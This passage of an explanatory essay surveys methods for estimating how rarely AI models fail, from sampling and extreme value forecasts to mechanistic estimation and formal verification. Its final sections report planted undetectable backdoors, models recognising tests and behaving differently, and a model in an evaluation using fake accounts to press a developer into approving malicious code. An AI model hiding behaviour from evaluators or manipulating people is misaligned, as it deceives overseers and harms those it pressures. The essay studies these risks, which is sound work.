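The most fragile assumption is that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in real use. If no input is more than *k* times as common in use as in the tests, the limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3*k*/*n*. The tests set no limit for a kind of input they leave out. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations are in a language that none of the 10,000 tests included. The chatbot could fail in every one of them. In a billion uses, that would add 10 million failures to the 300,000 that the original limit allows. An opponent can also make the untested kind of input as common as they like, as the attackers that beat KataGo did with their rings of stones.

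Developers can reduce this problem by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. They argue that most safety tests cover too little, don't resemble real use and are recognisable as tests.

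According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tried predicting failure rates for four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts of each kind of misbehaviour before they could see any data from real use. Because they couldn't adjust the forecasts afterwards, this was a much better check than most safety tests get.

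The rule of three still limits this method. Even if one model had answered all 1.3 million conversations without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 2,300 in a billion. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also notes that the simulation loses resolution when an event is rare enough. Old conversations also can't include anything people start doing only after the new model comes out.

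### Forecasting from the worst results

A tester can learn more from the same number of questions by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure. A question that a chatbot refused to answer might still get a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability of getting such an answer the question's elicitation probability. They used the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest among many more questions.

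Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one question in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for the riskiest questions, −log *Q*(*n*) falls roughly as a power of *n*:

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* · *n*⁻ᵏ

On a chart with logarithmic scales this is a straight line. The method fits the line to the ten riskiest questions in the test and extends it. With invented numbers, a test of 1,000 questions might give the first two rows of this table, and the line would give the others:

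| One question in | −log *Q* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

Here −log *Q* halves whenever the number of questions grows tenfold. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record.

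The team, mostly from Anthropic, tried this on Claude models from 2024, using questions about how to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions instead of a line to the riskiest ones. Underestimating is worse than overestimating here because it could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

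A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. Most of the experiments also measured only the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute, although a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment that looked for a key term anywhere in the answer, the method correctly forecast 75% of the time whether any question's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

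Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most a thousandfold, because checking a forecast for billions of questions would cost too much. They also drew the small and large sets of questions from the same source. Their method therefore accounts for the difference in scale between testing and use, but not for differences in what people ask.

### Counting failures that almost never happen

Measuring the probability of a harmful answer takes many samples when that probability is low. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five open models without trying to get around the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most probable answer to each question, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures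 were 0.3% and 17.9%. A test that asked each question once would have missed nearly all the questions that can draw a harmful answer from these two models.

To avoid asking 10,000 times, they used importance sampling. They sample answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, and then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer:

estimate = average of [P(answer, original model) / P(answer, altered model)] × [1 if harmful, otherwise 0]

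Suppose a fifth of the altered copy's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as probable from the copy as from the original. Each harmful answer counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the estimate for the original model is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples. With 500 samples from the original model, a tester would see no failures about 95% of the time. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting failures directly.

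Because these estimates took less computation, the team could study how much the wording of a question matters. They had another model rewrite each question in 25 ways without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Phi-4, the probability rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A low estimate for one wording is therefore little reassurance about other wordings of the same question.

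Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory to accurately predict the worst results on questions outside their test set. But they split the reworded questions at random between the test set and the questions held out from it, so most of the "unseen" questions were new wordings of ones in the test set. The method also requires the model's weights. A judge model labels which answers are harmful, so its labeling errors affect the estimate.

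*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model instead of building an altered copy. The method stops at intervals, uses the model's activations to identify the unfinished answers that seem most likely to go wrong, and devotes more of the remaining samples to them.

### Estimates from inside the network

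All these methods have to produce some examples of the failure. ARC, the group behind the ten-weight network, wants to estimate the probability of a failure even when nobody can find an example of it. This is possible in principle. If a program scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate how often a random input would give it, because every output is about equally likely.

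Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a small version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They gave random strings of tokens to transformers with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular rare token would be the model's first choice for the next token. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The estimation methods they compared could use only the equivalent of 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually miss the rare token.

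Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the rare token more likely. Another method needed only ordinary inputs. It recorded the activations just before the model's output, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. With 65,536 records, this gives 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the rare token, and it is correct only if the two parts vary independently of each other.

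All these methods beat plain sampling, and the two that searched for inputs did best. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. The method that recombined activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

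Parulekar and Liu proposed breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion might consist of nine steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 once the previous step has happened, and a tester can measure each step with a modest number of samples. They did this with activations rather than text, moving in stages towards activations that would produce the rare token. Their estimates were less biased but more scattered from token to token. Which method is best depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. A tester worried about a catastrophe may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate the probability.

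These methods still run the model on samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from ARC that makes estimates from the weights alone. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs, a bell curve, and works out the distribution of the activations layer by layer. For example, if a neuron's input *z* follows a standard bell curve, we can calculate without sampling that the average of max(0, *z*) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and that the probability of *z* exceeding 3 is about 1 in 740. In later layers the distribution is no longer exactly a bell curve, so the method also tracks the main ways it differs from one.

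In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was 10 to 100 times more efficient than sampling at estimating the average output. The advantage was greatest for rare events. Using as much computation as about 5,700 sample runs, the method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. With the same amount of computation, sampling does worse than always guessing zero. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling.

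This work is a serious attempt at the right problem, but nobody can use it to certify a chatbot. The networks in this study were untrained and had random weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that the next step, trained networks, will be much harder. Training can make particular departures from the bell curve very important, and the method would have to identify which ones to track. The current programs also often take longer to run than sampling, even when they do fewer calculations. Among trained networks, mechanistic estimates have clearly beaten sampling only on the one with ten weights.

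An estimate of this kind is also not a proof. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues give an example from number theory in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024). Among whole numbers near *e*ᴺ, where *N* is a billion, roughly one in a billion is prime. A stretch of 1,000 billion such numbers should contain about 1,000 primes, and we can be quite sure it contains between 500 and 2,000, but we may be unable to prove this. The estimate assumes that no one has missed a pattern, and in a trained network the missed pattern could be the fault itself.

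### What a proof can cover

Formal verification removes that doubt by proving that a network's output stays within stated bounds for every input in a stated region. A simple way to do this is to calculate the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have. The spam filter's neuron computed max(0, 1.2*x*₁ + 0.7*x*₂ − 2.1*x*₃ − 0.4), where *x*₁ counted the word "free", *x*₂ counted links and *x*₃ was 1 for a sender in the address book. Consider all strangers' messages with one to three uses of "free" and up to two links:

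lowest: 1.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 − 0.4 = 0.8

highest: 1.2 × 3 + 0.7 × 2 − 0.4 = 4.6

If the filter blocks a message whenever this activation exceeds 0.5, it will block every message in the region. Confirming this by testing would have meant trying all nine combinations. With 100 such counts, each with three possible values, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations, but the proof would still need only two sums. In a deeper network, the bounds for one layer become the input region for the next.

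The bounds get looser with every layer. Suppose two neurons both compute max(0, *x*) for an *x* between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the calculation treats the two neurons separately, each somewhere between 0 and 1, so it can conclude only that the result is between −1 and 1. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) describes such methods as sound but incomplete, meaning that any property they prove holds, but they may fail to prove one that is true. The paper also describes tighter bounds and reports that networks trained to keep the simple bounds narrow are easier to verify.

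Exact verification is possible too, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete for networks of neurons of the form max(0, …), which are called ReLUs. A fast method that worked for all such networks would also solve thousands of other problems in scheduling, routing and logic, and most computer scientists doubt that any such method exists. The reason is that ReLUs can do logic. If *x*, *y* and *z* are each 0 or 1, then 1 − *x* means "not *x*", and

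1 − max(0, 1 − *x* − *y* − *z*)

is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 otherwise. By combining such parts, one can turn a logic puzzle with many conditions into a network whose output reaches a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution. (A further small part keeps the inputs at exactly 0 or 1.) Proving that the output never reaches that value means proving that the puzzle can't be solved.

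NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and useful networks can be easier to verify. Once a verifier fixes which ReLUs are on and which are off, it has only a linear problem to solve, but 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ such patterns. Many ReLUs stay on or off throughout the region, as the spam filter's neuron did, so the verifier has to consider both cases only for the rest. Katz and colleagues used this to prove properties of experimental networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. They proved, for instance, that a network never gives certain advice when the other aircraft is in a certain range of positions.

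Later tools such as α,β-CROWN can handle image networks with millions of weights. They usually prove that no small change to the pixels of a given photograph changes the network's answer. Kohli and colleagues show a photograph of a sloth that a network labels a race car after a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof could rule out such errors for every change within that limit, which failed attacks can't do, however many are tried. It would still apply to only one photograph, and it wouldn't show that the network can recognise a sloth from behind. Verifiers are also far from being able to handle models with hundreds of billions of weights.

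### Nobody can write down what to prove

Larger and faster verifiers wouldn't solve a second problem. A proof needs a specification, an exact statement of what the network should do. Engineers could write one for the drones with a few numbers. For a photograph, "the same answer for every picture this close to it" is enough. But there is no such formula for requiring that a chatbot be honest, or that it not help anyone commit a crime. Kohli and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and chatbots have made this problem much larger.

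Some narrow requirements can be exact. For example, a developer could specify that a model never prints a valid credit card number, which can be defined exactly because such numbers have a fixed length and a check digit. The model could satisfy this and still leak a card number by spelling out the digits as words. If the developer forbids that too, the model could give the number in two halves. The specification has to cover every way of conveying the information, so the developer faces the same difficulty as testers in having to think of them all.

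The inputs are hard to specify too. For a photograph, small changes can be defined for a verifier by letting each pixel's value rise or fall by up to a set amount. But people can reword a question in many ways, and no numerical boundary separates rewordings that keep its meaning from those that change it.

Wu and Hilton suggest getting around the first difficulty by using another model's verdict to define a failure. For example, "the model writes buggy code" would mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. This definition is exact and could be useful for estimating probabilities. But a proof based on it would show only that GPT-4 never reports a bug in any of the model's possible outputs, which would include code with bugs that GPT-4 misses.

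### Hidden triggers and recognised tests

Tests can also miss failures that aren't spread among the inputs by chance. Someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor with a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are computationally infeasible to find with black-box tests. Estimating how often random inputs set off the backdoor wouldn't help much either, because the rate could be practically zero even though a person who knows the trigger can set off the backdoor every time.

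A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its results aren't a sample of its behaviour in use, so the rule of three doesn't apply however many tests it passes.

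Test results are already hard to interpret. During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that this model was the most aggressive of those tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. More scores from the same kind of test wouldn't settle this, because models would be expected to score well in either case.

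### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Developers of the strongest models still have to judge them despite these limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that the company's models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It concludes that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, how the company trained the current models, and tests of those models. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

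METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

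The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication or remove passages, although Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change. Such power would normally be a reason to suspect that a review is too kind, which makes this one's criticism more credible. The reassuring part of the verdict rests on the model's limited abilities, so it gets weaker as models become more capable.
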